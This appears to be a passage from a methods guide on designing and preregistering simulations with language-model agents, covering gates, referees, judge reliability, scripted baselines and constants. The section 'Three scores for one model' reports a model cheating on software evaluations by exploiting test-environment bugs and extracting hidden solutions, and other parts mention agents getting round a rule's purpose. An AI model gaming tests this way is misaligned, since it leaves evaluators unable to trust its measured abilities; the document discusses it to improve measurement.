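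Gates also take time, and a badly placed one can stop a study from measuring what it was meant to measure. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) collects 248 times that senior researchers corrected the plans of language-model agents running research projects. Several of the corrections concern gates.

One project studied how the parameters of simulated cloth change with resolution in space and time. The agent planned to wait to run a three-by-three grid of resolutions until its theoretical predictions had beaten a baseline in a statistical test. But the project's purpose was to measure that grid, and the measurements were needed whether the predictions were good or bad. The senior researcher told the agent to start on five of the nine cells and to use the baseline only to judge the size of the errors.

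Another project lacked a gate. The agent planned to take its first measurements from a new setup at the full 200 items per cell, although a bug had already forced the project to discard one full-size batch. The corrected plan ran 20 items per cell first. When Sun and colleagues offered both plans to five frontier models, the models chose the full-size batch in seven of ten responses.

A check can also be too small to be informative. A third agent planned to stop three training runs at 1,000 steps each to see whether they were worth continuing. Training was already known to fail at that length, so the check would have produced the same result for any seed. The senior researcher asked for one run of the full 8,000 steps instead.

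These projects were not simulations of agent societies. Sun and colleagues also deliberately chose cases on which models' answers varied, so the counts do not measure how often such mistakes happen. They treat the senior researcher's plan as the correct one, and support that judgement with each project's later history. The reasoning in these cases still applies to such simulations. Before adding a gate, researchers can write down what they will do if it passes and if it fails. If the answers are the same, as with the cloth grid, the gate only causes delay.

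If the answers differ, the gate still has to be worth its cost. Let c be the cost of the gate, C the cost of the run it protects, and q the chance that the gate catches a fault that would have made the run useless. The gate saves money on average when q is greater than c / C. Qian's gate cost $8.76 and protected about $130 of further spending, so it was worth running if q was above roughly 7 percent. Both earlier attempts had failed, which made the decision easy. One batch of 200 items had also been lost, and a trial at a tenth of that size saves money on average if q is above 10 percent.

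A gate should be about equally likely to pass whether the hypothesis is true or false, because otherwise it is itself a small test of the hypothesis. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) uses a gate that does test the hypothesis. A pilot passes only if its main effect exceeds the noise in the baseline by three standard deviations, with as few as three seeds. This can be a sensible way to choose among many ideas for compressing models, and the project keeps a public-style catalogue of the ones it abandons. In a study meant to estimate how agents behave, the same gate would discard real but modest effects and pass ones that look large by chance, and any estimate that included the pilot would be too large.

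## Writing and testing the referee

In the phased plan, researchers finish the referee before any AI agent acts. Ordinary runs are usually easy to score. The harder cases are a reply that the code can't read, a run that crashes halfway, or an agent that finds a loophole. If researchers decide how to score these cases after seeing the results, they can end up choosing a rule for the conclusion it produces.

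### What the referee has to settle

The questions below concern a simulated market in which two language-model agents, a buyer and a seller, negotiate a price. Each question needs a written answer before any run counts toward the results. Another study might reasonably choose different rules from the examples given here.

| Question | A possible rule |
|---|---|
| What is a success? | Both agents accept a price that leaves each of them a profit |
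| How does the code read a reply? | It takes the number on the last line that begins with "PRICE", and asks once more if there is none |
| What if an agent refuses to negotiate? | The run counts as "no deal" |
| What if a call to the model crashes? | The code repeats the identical call up to five times |
| What if time runs out? | After 20 rounds without agreement, the run counts as "no deal" |
| How do ties count? | If both agents earn the same profit, neither wins |
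| What is cheating? | An agent uses the other's private costs, obtained through a fault in the code; the run counts as a failure, and the researchers list it separately |
| When is a run void? | The world's code crashed or sent an agent the wrong payoffs; the next seed on a fixed list replaces the run |

Even a simple count can depend on its definition. *Explore or Confirm?* measured how often agents in a simulated laboratory used a measurement on a candidate they had already ordered. Every agent started with one candidate whose value it knew, and many ordered that one again. The study reports the share of repeats under both definitions. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, repeats made up 75 to 96 percent of measurements if these orders count as repeats, and 57 to 75 percent if they don't. In a scripted protocol that measures everything three times, the share is 66.7 percent. All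 15 combinations are above that figure when these orders are counted as repeats, but six fall below it when they aren't.

How researchers count timeouts and refusals can reverse a comparison. Suppose condition A ends in 9 successes, 6 failures and 5 timeouts, and condition B in 10 successes and 10 failures. B succeeds 50 percent of the time. A succeeds 60 percent of the time if the researchers drop the timeouts, but only 45 percent if they count them as failures.

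Such gaps in the data often cluster in one condition. In *Specification Before Generation*, Dhuri (2026) tested whether placing a fixed 267-word list of requirements before a programming task reduces certain defects in the code that language models write. Sixteen of the 500 programs were cut short, and 14 of those came from the condition with the list. A program that stops halfway has fewer lines in which a referee can find a defect, so the truncation could have made the list look better than it was, but the effect here was small. The referee found 148 defects in the 250 programs written without the list, or about 0.6 per program, and 23 in the 250 written with it. If the 14 truncated programs had contained defects at the same rate as those written without the list, they would have added about eight to the 23.

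Filling in a value for an unreadable reply can do more damage. In the faulty first pass of Qian's betting market, many agents used up the reply length limit on reasoning before stating a bet. The code replaced each missing bet with an even spread over all eight outcomes, so the changes in wealth came mainly from these replacements rather than the agents' decisions. Where no neutral choice exists, researchers can score the doubtful case against their own hypothesis. A side experiment in *Explore or Confirm?* counted a missing order as a new candidate, which lowered the share of repeats, which the hypothesis predicted would be high.

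Ties are rarer but can still decide whether a prediction passes. Qian predicted that agents in one market would finish in order of how well informed they were, in at least four of five seeds. In one seed, the two less informed agents lost everything and tied at zero. Qian counted the tie as a miss, and the prediction passed with exactly four.

Researchers should be able to declare a run void without knowing its score. A server failure qualifies because it doesn't depend on what the agent decided. Reaching the output limit is less clear, because running on too long is part of the agent's behaviour. *Explore or Confirm?* excluded nine of 80 runs because the model Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no final answer, and eight of those nine had reached the output limit. A later check found that including the nine runs left the comparison unchanged.

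### Three scores for one model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed in June 2026 how much one scoring rule can matter. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *50 percent time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported that the model's detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions.

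METR published the estimate under three different rules, which R&D World reports as follows:

| Attempts with detected cheating count as | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Nothing; METR leaves them out | About 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

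Counting cheating as failure measures the work a model completes honestly when it is free to cheat, so a model gets no credit for a task it could have solved but cheated on. Counting it as success treats finding the hidden answer as equal to doing the work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving the attempts out throws away data from some of the most informative tasks. This loss helps to explain the very wide confidence interval.

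METR's standard rule predates the test, so METR did not choose 11.3 hours after seeing the alternatives. But having a rule in advance did not make the estimate reliable. It also depends on which attempts METR recognised as cheating, because any that METR missed counted as successes under all three rules.

Researchers running a simulation can choose the rule that matches their estimand, freeze it as the primary one, and commit to reporting the other two as well. Because they build the simulated world themselves, they can also remove many of the agents' opportunities to cheat. For example, an agent can't read the other side's private costs if its program can't access the file that contains them.

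### Code, language models and people

| | Code | Language-model judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | Moves, payments, changes to a database | Large amounts of free text | Meaning and intent in a smaller sample |
| Typical faults | Cases without a rule; side effects on the simulated world | Sensitivity to wording, order and labels; different answers to the same request | Fatigue, disagreement, guessing which condition a record comes from |
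| What to freeze | The code, its software versions, and the moment in the run when it scores | Exact model version, full prompt, settings, order of the options, number of calls, rule for disagreement | Instructions, practice examples, number of raters per record, what they may see, rule for disagreement |

Code is usually the best referee when the record consists of moves and numbers, because anyone can rerun it and inspect every step. Researchers can sometimes design the simulated world so that code is enough. For example, if agents have to submit their final price in a separate field, researchers don't need a language model to work out the agreed price from the conversation.

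A study of lying or persuasion will probably need a judge that can interpret text. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, list weaknesses that earlier research had found in language-model judges. Some judges change their verdict when two answers swap places, and some favour longer answers or their own. Favouring their own answers is a particular risk in agent studies, where it is tempting to use one model as both agent and judge.

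As with the agents, recording the judge's exact version doesn't keep its behaviour constant. Zhu and Zhang point out that a provider can change the software that runs a dated version without changing its weights. Even when they ran a judge on their own hardware, with software designed to make its output repeatable, pairs of well-formed rankings differed 1.3 percent of the time on a quiet machine and 10.7 percent on a busy one. Researchers should therefore store every verdict and the prompt that produced it.

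The rule for disagreement has to cover every combination of answers. Three calls with two possible labels always produce a majority, but with three labels all three calls may differ, so researchers have to specify in the plan whether a person then decides or the record counts as "unclear". Zhu and Zhang rule out repeatedly calling the judge until its answers agree, and dropping answers that don't fit, because in both cases the results determine which data are kept.

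### Records with known answers

The simplest test is to hand-write records whose correct scores are obvious and check that the referee produces those scores. Programmers call such prepared examples *fixtures*.

Dhuri's referee consists of nine small programs, or checkers, that each look for one kind of defect, such as a password written directly into the code. For each of the 50 tasks, Dhuri prepared a weak solution that had to trigger every checker assigned to the task and a strong one that had to pass all nine. All 50 pairs behaved as required at the freeze, and again when Dhuri repeated the test after the experiment. Dhuri separately tested the checkers on eleven examples of known bad code and eleven of known good code. During development, Dhuri found two faults in the checkers and turned the examples that exposed them into permanent tests, so that a later change couldn't bring the faults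 back unnoticed.

The fixtures must include both weak and strong solutions. A referee that flags everything would pass a test made up only of weak solutions, and one that flags nothing would pass a test made up only of strong ones.

A referee can also score a run correctly but corrupt later scores by changing the data it checks. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found this problem in a study using τ-bench, where agents serve a simulated user by calling tools that change a database. The scoring function resets the database, carries out the correct actions and compares the result with the agent's, but doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own program, which uses the score immediately. But Chen's program scored each run again after the session had ended, when the database already held the correct solution.

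The stored labels therefore showed 4,194 database passes in 4,320 runs. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, only 2,883 runs passed. Overall success also requires certain words in the agent's reply, and that rate fell from 94.3 to 65.5 percent. The fault had added between 24 and 34 points to each agent's score, and correcting it changed which agent came first.

Chen's remedy is a set of eight checks. Five concern side effects and consistency:

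- Scoring a run doesn't change the world.
- Scoring it twice gives the same result.
- The order in which the program scores the runs makes no difference.
- If the referee crashes, it restores the world and reports the error.
- After the session ends, the world still holds what the agent left, with no extra actions.

The other three use known answers. An agent that does nothing must fail, and so must one that says the right words without taking the actions. The correct solution and an accepted alternative spelling must both pass.

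The "do nothing" agent is especially useful here because it would have exposed Chen's original fault. It would have passed the database check, since the database contained the correct solution whatever the agent had done. The test only works if the agent goes through the whole program in the same order as a real run. Testing the scoring function alone would have missed the fault, because it would have shown a correct value.

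Chen then tested the checks by inserting seven kinds of fault into working referees, such as making the referee pass every run. The checks detected all seven kinds and 54 of 57 individual versions, and raised no false alarm on the repaired referee. The evidence comes mainly from one benchmark, and the method couldn't be carried over to a second one. Still, inserting faults takes little effort and shows whether the checks can detect them.

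### Scripted agents and missing rules

Scripted agents test the world and the referee together. Researchers need at least one that should win, one that should lose, and a pair that should tie. It helps if the expected score can be calculated by hand. In the simulated laboratory of *Explore or Confirm?*, for example, an agent that measures 20 candidates three times each makes 40 repeat measurements out of 60, so the referee should report 66.7 percent. In a check of that study's released software, one of the scripted strategies got exactly the same scores as before.

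Scripted agents can also expose situations that the rules don't cover. In one of Qian's markets, two "clones" saw the same coin toss and a third agent saw a different one. Qian predicted that the clones would finish 40 rounds with nearly equal wealth. But in one round of one of the five seeds, no agent had staked anything on the actual outcome. There were no winners to split the pool, so the payout was zero divided by zero and Qian could not score the seed.

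Only two of the other four seeds had a gap within the 10 percent limit. The prediction required four out of five, so it failed regardless of the missing seed. If three of the four had passed, the verdict would have depended on how to count the missing seed, and there was no rule for that.

A test with three scripted agents would have revealed the problem almost immediately. Each agent knows the result of one of three coin tosses, which leaves four of the eight outcomes possible. If each stakes everything on one of those four at random, then in each round all three miss with probability (3/4)³, or 42 percent. Qian could then have frozen a rule for that case, such as returning all the stakes.

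Scripted agents are less help when real agents follow a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. In *Explore or Confirm?*, for example, agents got round the cap on repeat orders by proposing new names. The simulated laboratory rejects an order for a candidate that doesn't work and allows three replacements before the agent loses that measurement. In the study's runs without the cap, the laboratory rejected 72 percent of new names. If that rate applied independently to each attempt, an agent forced to propose a new candidate would lose the measurement about 27 percent of the time (0.72⁴).

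The rule allowed new names, so the agents had not cheated. But the experiment was meant to measure how agents divide a budget, and with the cap in place it would partly have measured how well they guess which candidates work. To script an agent that evades the cap, a researcher would first have had to think of the evasion.

### Scoring the same record again

A referee written in code should give the same record the same score every time, but a language-model judge often won't, so researchers have to measure how much its scores vary.

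Zhu and Zhang wanted a judge to read partial solutions to arithmetic problems and estimate whether each would end in the right answer. The judge model replied with the letter A or B, and the code recorded the probability it gave to the letter that meant "correct". Zhu and Zhang used these probabilities to rank four solutions to each problem, and repeated some of the questions with the meanings of A and B reversed. Their preregistered gate required a median rank correlation of at least 0.90 between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order.

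The result was −0.63, so swapping the letters tended to reverse the ranking. The delivery record showed no sign of this, since 1,814 of 1,816 calls had returned an answer. The probabilities had also changed by a median of only 0.023, within the limit of 0.03. A researcher who checked only those two figures would have accepted the judge.

Zhu and Zhang repaired this fault by asking every question both ways and averaging the answers. This time every call succeeded, but the rank correlation between repeats was still only 0.40. In about 84 percent of the problems, the four solutions were either all correct or all wrong, so tiny fluctuations in the judge's probabilities decided their order. More calls would probably not have solved this, since none of 500 attempts passed the gate in a simulation of the design with up to 748,000 calls.

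In a later campaign, a judge ranked ten solutions at a time. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 identical requests again the next day and required the full ranking to match in 99 of them. It matched in 78. The same 100 pairs of rankings look quite different under other measures of agreement:

| What has to match | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The complete order of all ten | 78 percent |
| The solution in first place | 95 percent |
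| The order of any two solutions | 98.6 percent |

A researcher who chose among these measures after seeing the results could call the same judge unreliable or almost perfectly stable. The measure should depend on how the study uses the judge. If only the winner matters, agreement on first place is the right test, and requiring agreement on the complete order would mean rejecting a usable judge.

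In a follow-up, repeats matched 80.5 percent of the time on the same day and 80.0 percent on different days, so waiting a day did not cause the disagreement. Judges from four providers had median agreement of between 74 and 88 percent. No judge of this kind could have met the 99 percent requirement with single calls, and Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2 percent of the study's calls would have shown that neither gate could be passed. Combining several calls into one ranking would help. In their simulation, two rankings that each combined five calls were identical 98 percent of the time.

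A comparable test for an agent study could be quite small. Researchers could have the judge score 50 hand-made or pilot records five times each, reversing the labels and the order of the options in some calls, and count how often the verdict changes. They should do this before deciding how much agreement to require.

### When the referee is consistently wrong

A referee can pass every repeat test and still measure the wrong thing. Dhuri acknowledges that a program can pass all nine checkers and still be incorrect, because the checkers look only for named defects. Zhu and Zhang tested a judge on solutions into which they had inserted errors of known size. The judge could separate wrong solutions from right ones, but its scores depended on the type of error, not the size, so they were not a reliable measure of how serious an error was.

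Testing validity therefore requires a check that doesn't rely on the same referee. Dhuri ran Bandit, a security scanner developed independently of the study. It found 53 medium or serious problems in the programs written without the list and 11 in those written with it, which supports the main result. Dhuri also audited by hand 18 defects that the checkers had reported. All 18 were real, but Dhuri was the only auditor and had also written the checkers. With n correct findings and no errors, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the share of false alarms is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 15 percent for 18 findings and 5 percent for 60. An audit of reported defects also can't show how many the checkers missed.

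Errors do the most harm when they differ between conditions. Suppose a judge detects a share s of the runs in which an agent lies, and wrongly flags a share f of the honest ones. If agents lie in a share p of runs, the judge reports a rate of

s × p + f × (1 − p)

Now suppose that in both conditions agents lie in 20 percent of runs and the judge detects 80 percent of the lies. In condition A, it wrongly flags 5 percent of honest runs. In condition B, the agents have a more formal persona, which the judge tends to misclassify as evasion, and it wrongly flags 25 percent. The judge will therefore flag 20 percent of all runs in A and 36 percent in B. The 16-point difference comes entirely from the judge's errors, and rerunning the simulation with new seeds will reproduce it.

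To detect this, people who don't know which condition each record came from can read a random sample from both A and B, including records that the judge did not flag. The researchers then estimate s and f separately for each condition. The frozen plan should state the sample size and what will happen if the error rates differ, for example that the verdict on lying becomes "cannot answer".

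## Setting constants and thresholds from the rules of the simulation

A plan for a simulation contains dozens of numbers, from the size of the world to the cut-offs in the verdict rule. Researchers can steer the conclusion by adjusting almost any of them after seeing how the agents behave. They can't do this with a number that follows from the simulation's rules, because anyone who has the rules can calculate it, and it doesn't depend on what the agents do.

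Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, used such a number to check a training experiment. A small language model practises office tasks in a simulated company and makes eight attempts at each. In one version, a deliberately unreliable grader marks each successful attempt as a failure with probability 0.1. When all eight attempts are in fact successful, they receive a mixture of marks with probability

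1 − 0.9⁸ − 0.1⁸ ≈ 0.57

because the marks agree only if the grader gets none of them wrong or all of them wrong. Sakib registered a prediction of 0.57, give or take 0.07. The marks were mixed in 2,080 of 3,726 such groups, or 55.8 percent. The model's behaviour could not have changed this rate, so the match shows that the code adds errors as intended and is no evidence about the model. The margin of 0.07 doesn't follow from any rule, and Sakib simply had to pick it.

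### Three kinds of constant

Researchers can obtain a constant in one of three ways, and the plan should label each number accordingly:

- *Derived* constants follow from the rules by algebra.
- *Measured* constants come from running scripted agents in the finished world, when the algebra is too hard.
- *Chosen* constants are judgements, which need a stated reason.

Many thresholds combine a derived part with a chosen one.

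| Number | Kind |
|---|---|
| Variance of agents spread evenly over Qian's 16 positions: 21.25 | Derived |
| Share of that variance that a condition must reach: 25 percent | Chosen |
| Exponents that Qian's theory predicts: +1 and −1 | Derived, from the theory |
| Width of the acceptance bands: 0.4 on either side | Chosen |
| Tool calls allowed in Sakib's tasks: 7 plus 2 for each change the task requires, up to 21 | Chosen, then checked on a scripted agent, which needed 6.6 calls on average and never exceeded the limit |

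Without labels, a chosen number can look like a derived one. A reader who sees "variance of at least 5.31" will probably assume the whole figure was calculated. If the plan gives it as 25 percent of 21.25, the reader can see that 21.25 was derived and that the 25 percent was a choice they can question.

The best defence of a chosen number is to report what would have happened under other choices. The floor in Qian's experiment was 25 percent of 21.25. No condition had an average variance above 1.41, so any floor above 6.7 percent would have excluded all nine. Six conditions had to pass, which would have required a floor of about 2 percent, so the choice of 25 percent did not affect the verdict.

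A derivation also leaves some freedom, because the researcher chooses both the rules and the reference point. Qian compared the agents with an even spread, but could have used the largest possible variance on positions 0 to 15, which is 7.5² = 56.25, with half the agents at each end. A quarter of that is 14.06, a much stricter floor. The calculation describes the experiment only if the code follows the written rules. Farzulla lists a preference sampler that ignored plus and minus signs among the faults that can produce a spurious finding about coordination.

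### Working out Qian's numbers

The rules of Qian's betting experiment fix how much an agent can learn from an unreliable sensor. A *nat* is the unit of information that results from using natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. Before a fair coin toss, an agent's uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Suppose the agent then reads a sensor that reports the wrong side one time in ten. The remaining uncertainty is

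−0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 = 0.230 + 0.095 = 0.325 nats

so the reading is worth 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. A sensor that is wrong one time in four is worth only 0.131. Qian could therefore predict the order in which three agents with a perfect sensor, a good one and a poor one would finish in a betting market. The original plan had tested this prediction in markets where every agent had the same amount of information, so there was no order to predict. Qian corrected it before the runs.

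The same kind of calculation showed that perfect agents could not have met one of the thresholds. In one test, an agent sees a coin toss unrelated to the outcome, and a second agent learns only whether that coin matches the outcome. Neither observation is useful alone, but together they reveal the outcome. Qian required the pair to gain at least half of ln 2, or 0.347 nats, from combining their information. But the frozen method combined it by multiplying the probabilities each agent reported. Perfect agents would each report 50–50, the product would also be 50–50, and the gain would be zero. Qian noticed this while writing the code and, before any run of the experiment, changed the method so that a single agent saw both observations.

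In the population experiment, Qian planned to compare two levers, the bonus γ and the parameter g, by changing each by 0.5. This step size was a problem because the peak reward is 12g. Starting from γ = 6 and g = 0.7, raising γ by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the bonus, but lowering g by 0.5 takes 6 off the peak reward, a change twelve times as large. Only the change in g crosses the boundary where the bonus equals the peak reward, and only that change moved the population to position 0, which it did in all eight seeds. Qian treats this result as exploratory.

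### A dry run with agents that follow the payouts

Qian tested the analysis code on mock data, but the paper doesn't describe a trial with scripted agents that always take the best-paying position. Judging from the published rules, all 20 of these agents would gather on one position in every condition, if the dividend for sitting together is ignored.

| γ | g | 12g | Best position | Variance of scripted agents | Mean position of real agents | Variance of real agents |
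|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 10.2 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 8.4 | 12 | 0 | 11.9 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 12.0 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 8.4 | 12 | 0 | 10.6 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 11.9 | 0.73 |
| 18 | 0.25 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 18 | 0.7 | 8.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 18 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 10.6 | 1.41 |

If agents were perfectly rational, the frozen floor of 5.31 would exclude all nine conditions and the verdict would be "cannot answer". The design could therefore test the scaling law only if real agents were noisy.

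We can also estimate from the rules how noisy the agents would have to be. Suppose each agent picks a random position a share ε of the time and the best one otherwise. If the best position is d steps from the middle of the row, the variance is roughly 21.25ε + d²ε(1 − ε). For the variance to reach the floor, agents would have to choose at random about 14 percent of the time where position 12 is best, and about half as often where position 0 is best. But Qian also required a mean position of at most 10. Where position 12 is best, the mean is 12 − 4.5ε, so ε would have to be at least 44 percent. Six conditions had to qualify and position 0 is best in only three, so agents of this kind would have had to ignore the payouts almost half the time. Real agents may be noisy in other ways, for example by choosing positions that are nearly the best, so the 44 percent is only an illustration.

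A dry run would also have exposed a missing threshold. In the comparison of the two levers, an effect had to exceed a threshold that Qian planned to calculate from the variation between seeds in the qualifying conditions. No conditions qualified, so the threshold could not be calculated. Qian reported the comparison as inconclusive rather than invent a replacement.

I think the experiment was worth running even if this calculation was available beforehand. Scripted agents gather on one position because their author programmed them to, and language models might not. In one of Qian's two earlier attempts, a small model's agents stayed almost evenly scattered in every condition, with variances between about 18 and 21. A stronger model's agents could easily have ended up somewhere between gathered and scattered, as many theories about steering populations of agents assume. The language-model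 agents were also less predictable than the scripted ones. With γ at 6 and g at 0.7, seven seeds ended near the peak, but in the eighth almost all the agents went to position 0, where the pay was lower. The dry run's main benefit would have been a better plan, with the spread of the agents as the main prediction and the scaling law as a follow-up that depended on it.

### A scripted agent as a yardstick

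In a more complicated simulation, researchers often can't calculate what a good score is. In *FromPitch2Board* (Zang, 2026), language models manage a football club. No formula gives the number of league points a competent manager should win with a weak squad and little money, so Zang measured it.

Zang wrote a *greedy* manager, a script that takes whichever action scores best at that moment under a fixed formula. To pick a team, for example, it starts from each player's rating and subtracts 8 for playing out of position, plus further amounts for tiredness and poor fitness. It gets the same information as the language models. Zang ran it with 100 seeds for each of the four scenarios and each level of responsibility, and froze the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its points. A language model's score is then

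Z = (the model's average points − μ) / σ

GPT-5.6 scored 0.70 when it only coached the team, meaning its average was above the greedy manager's mean by 0.70 of that manager's standard deviation. Zang also checked that the scale ranks weak scripts below strong ones. A scripted coach that acted at random scored −1.83, one that picked the best eleven players scored −0.30, and the greedy one scored 0.08 on the evaluation seeds.

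The greedy coach didn't score exactly zero because eight seasons per scenario vary by chance and the calibration has some error. With 100 seeds, μ is uncertain by about σ/√100, or 0.1 on the Z scale, and averaging four scenarios reduces this to 0.05. Zang's standard errors don't include this calibration error. The omission hardly matters when comparing two models in the same role, because both are measured against the same μ.

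The yardstick also depends on judgements in the script. When GPT-5.6 took over transfers and budgets as well as coaching, its average points rose slightly, from 46.1 to 46.8, but its score fell from 0.70 to 0.08. This happened because Zang calibrated each role separately, and GPT-5.6 gained much less from its new powers than the yardstick for that role required. That yardstick depends partly on how well the script trades, and Zang chose the script's selling prices, which are 1.1 times valuation for a spare player and 1.8 times for a regular starter. Zang therefore relies on a direct comparison of points to show that the extra duties hurt GPT-5.6. It had won 11.3 points more when it could buy players but not sell them than it did as full manager. A researcher who could edit the script after seeing the models play could raise or lower all their scores, so the script has to be frozen along with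 μ and σ.

Scripted agents can also show whether a target is achievable. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, rebuilt 30 classic social experiments as simulations and checked whether language-model agents reproduced the direction of the effect found in people. The score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the opposite direction. The best model scored only 0.453. To check whether the simulated worlds themselves ruled out a higher score, Zheng and colleagues ran scripted, rule-based agents in the same worlds with the same local information. These agents scored 0.853, and their average effect was in the right direction in all 30 experiments, though not for every seed.

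This is good evidence that the targets can be reached. But GLM-5.3, the language model that wrote the rules, knew exactly how each world worked, and the agents in the main experiment did not. The result doesn't show that an agent without this knowledge should be expected to score 0.853, so that score would be a poor pass mark.

One of the 30 experiments shows how to use a scripted agent to find the right value for "no effect". Twelve readers in turn vote on a comment that starts with a score of either 0 or +1. In one seed, every reader voted for it in both conditions, and the final scores were 12 and 13. An agent that votes for everything always produces this one-point gap, so a researcher using the final score would have to compare the gap with 1, not 0. Zheng and colleagues avoided the problem by counting only the later votes.

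### Constants that need real agents

Some constants depend on what AI agents do, and neither algebra nor a script can supply them. They include task difficulty, reply length, and the amount of a resource that agents share.

Another experiment that Zheng and colleagues rebuilt tested whether more of a common stock survives when the eight agents drawing on it can see what each of the others takes. The stock started at 80 units, and the agents took about 68 or 69 in the first round. By the third round it was almost empty in both conditions, which left no room for a difference. Zheng and colleagues don't regard this as clear evidence of no effect. A researcher could have calculated from the rules whether the agents were able to empty the stock, but not whether they would.

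Limits on reply length are similar. Zang gave two DeepSeek models, Pro and Flash, different allowances for reasoning before each decision, and compared their average points over two scenarios:

| Limit on reasoning | Pro | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 56.6 | 66.9 |
| 8,192 tokens | 64.8 | 61.5 |
| So high that it never applied | 59.8 | 65.1 |

Flash is ahead by ten points under the tightest limit and behind under the middle one. Each figure comes from only 16 seasons, so some of this may be chance, but a researcher who chose the limit after seeing the results could name either model the winner. For the main comparison, Zang used the limit that never took effect. This is a sensible default if researchers can afford the replies, because they can commit to it without knowing how long the replies will be.

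Sakib had to rebuild the environment. The main question was whether a model learns faster when all eight attempts at a task get the same random faults, such as a failed tool call, instead of different ones. Sharing the faults makes the comparison between attempts fairer, but only to the extent that faults affect the results. Sakib calls the fraction of the variation in reward that the faults explain the *luck share*. Sharing the faults removes exactly that fraction of the variance in the difference between two attempts.

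Before training, Sakib predicted with 60 percent confidence that the luck share would be at least 0.15. The first calibration measured 0.03, so sharing the faults would have removed only 3 percent of the variance. Even that may have been an overestimate, since the study's method gives about 0.03 on average when faults have no effect.

The calibration also revealed defects. The code had assigned faults by call number, so an agent that made one extra call met different faults from then on. One tool rejected numeric postal codes, and the test tasks were *saturated*, meaning the results had little room to vary. Sakib rebuilt the environment twice, the second time after an outside review, and froze the plan on 8 September 2026. In the final version, the luck share before training was between 0.33 and 0.38.

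The frozen plan again required a luck share of at least 0.15, and this time the experiment passed. Sakib lists the original prediction as failed, describes all three versions, keeps the calibration records, and states that the mixture of faults was calibrated to give luck an appreciable role. These disclosures let readers treat the luck share of 0.33 to 0.38 as something Sakib built into the environment, when the pass alone would look like a successful prediction about office work.

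Disclosure shows readers which results the constants could have influenced, though it doesn't make the constants independent of the agents. Here the rebuilding favoured the method under test, since shared faults can help more when luck matters more. The method still missed both of its registered criteria for faster learning. Sakib also discloses that one of the 14 training runs had finished before the freeze, that its results were known when a secondary threshold was set, and that the final test tasks had been used in earlier trials. The final test scores are therefore weaker evidence than scores on tasks not used before would have been.

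### Someone who has never seen an agent play

A simple test works for every constant in a plan: could someone who had never seen an AI agent play have written it down?

| Constant | Could they have written it down? | What the plan should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Qian's 21.25, 0.368 nats and boundary at 12g | Yes, by calculation | The calculation |
| Zang's μ and σ for the greedy manager | Yes, by running the script | The script, its seeds and the date of the calibration |
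| Qian's 25 percent | Yes, as a judgement, but Qian froze it after the capability gate | The reason, what Qian had seen by then, and the results under other values |
| Qian's limit of 900 tokens for a bet | No; Qian raised it from 600 after most replies proved unreadable | The old limit and the share of unreadable replies |
| Sakib's mixture of faults | No | Every version of the environment, including the failed calibration |

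The test checks only for tuning, so a constant can pass it and still be a poor choice. Someone who had never seen an agent could have written down Qian's requirement of 0.347 nats, but no agent could have met it under the original method. Researchers may also have good reasons to use a constant that fails the test. A reply limit that cuts off most of the bets is useless even if it was set in advance, so they may need to change it after seeing some runs. They should then record which runs they had seen when they set the new limit.

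## Fixing the estimators and the treatment of uncertainty

Two researchers who agree on the world, the referee and every constant can still reach opposite conclusions from the same records, because a question like "did trading volume change?" doesn't specify what to calculate. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) measured how much that choice can change a result. They gave 150 AI agents the same ten years of trading records for SPY, a fund that tracks the American stock market, and had each one test six hypotheses independently.

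To measure trading volume, 90 of the 150 agents added up dollars and found growth of about 6 percent a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 5 percent a year. Both results are correct, because the fund's price roughly doubled over the period and people traded fewer shares for more money. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points across all the agents, but at most 0.25 points within each group.

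The instructions left "volume" undefined. They defined the quoted spread as the gap between the best buying and selling prices. All 150 agents found that it had fallen, and the middle half of their estimates spanned only 0.43 points. The instructions also defined the realised spread, but gave no method for averaging it over trades. Some agents weighted all trades equally and others weighted them by size, and the middle half of the estimates spanned 5.3 points. Researchers face the same choice in agent simulations when some runs contain more decisions than others, because they can average over decisions or over runs.

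Someone who asks only one model how to measure market efficiency, even repeatedly, could easily mistake that model's usual choice for a consensus. All 50 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 used the variance ratio, while 87 of the 100 running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation.

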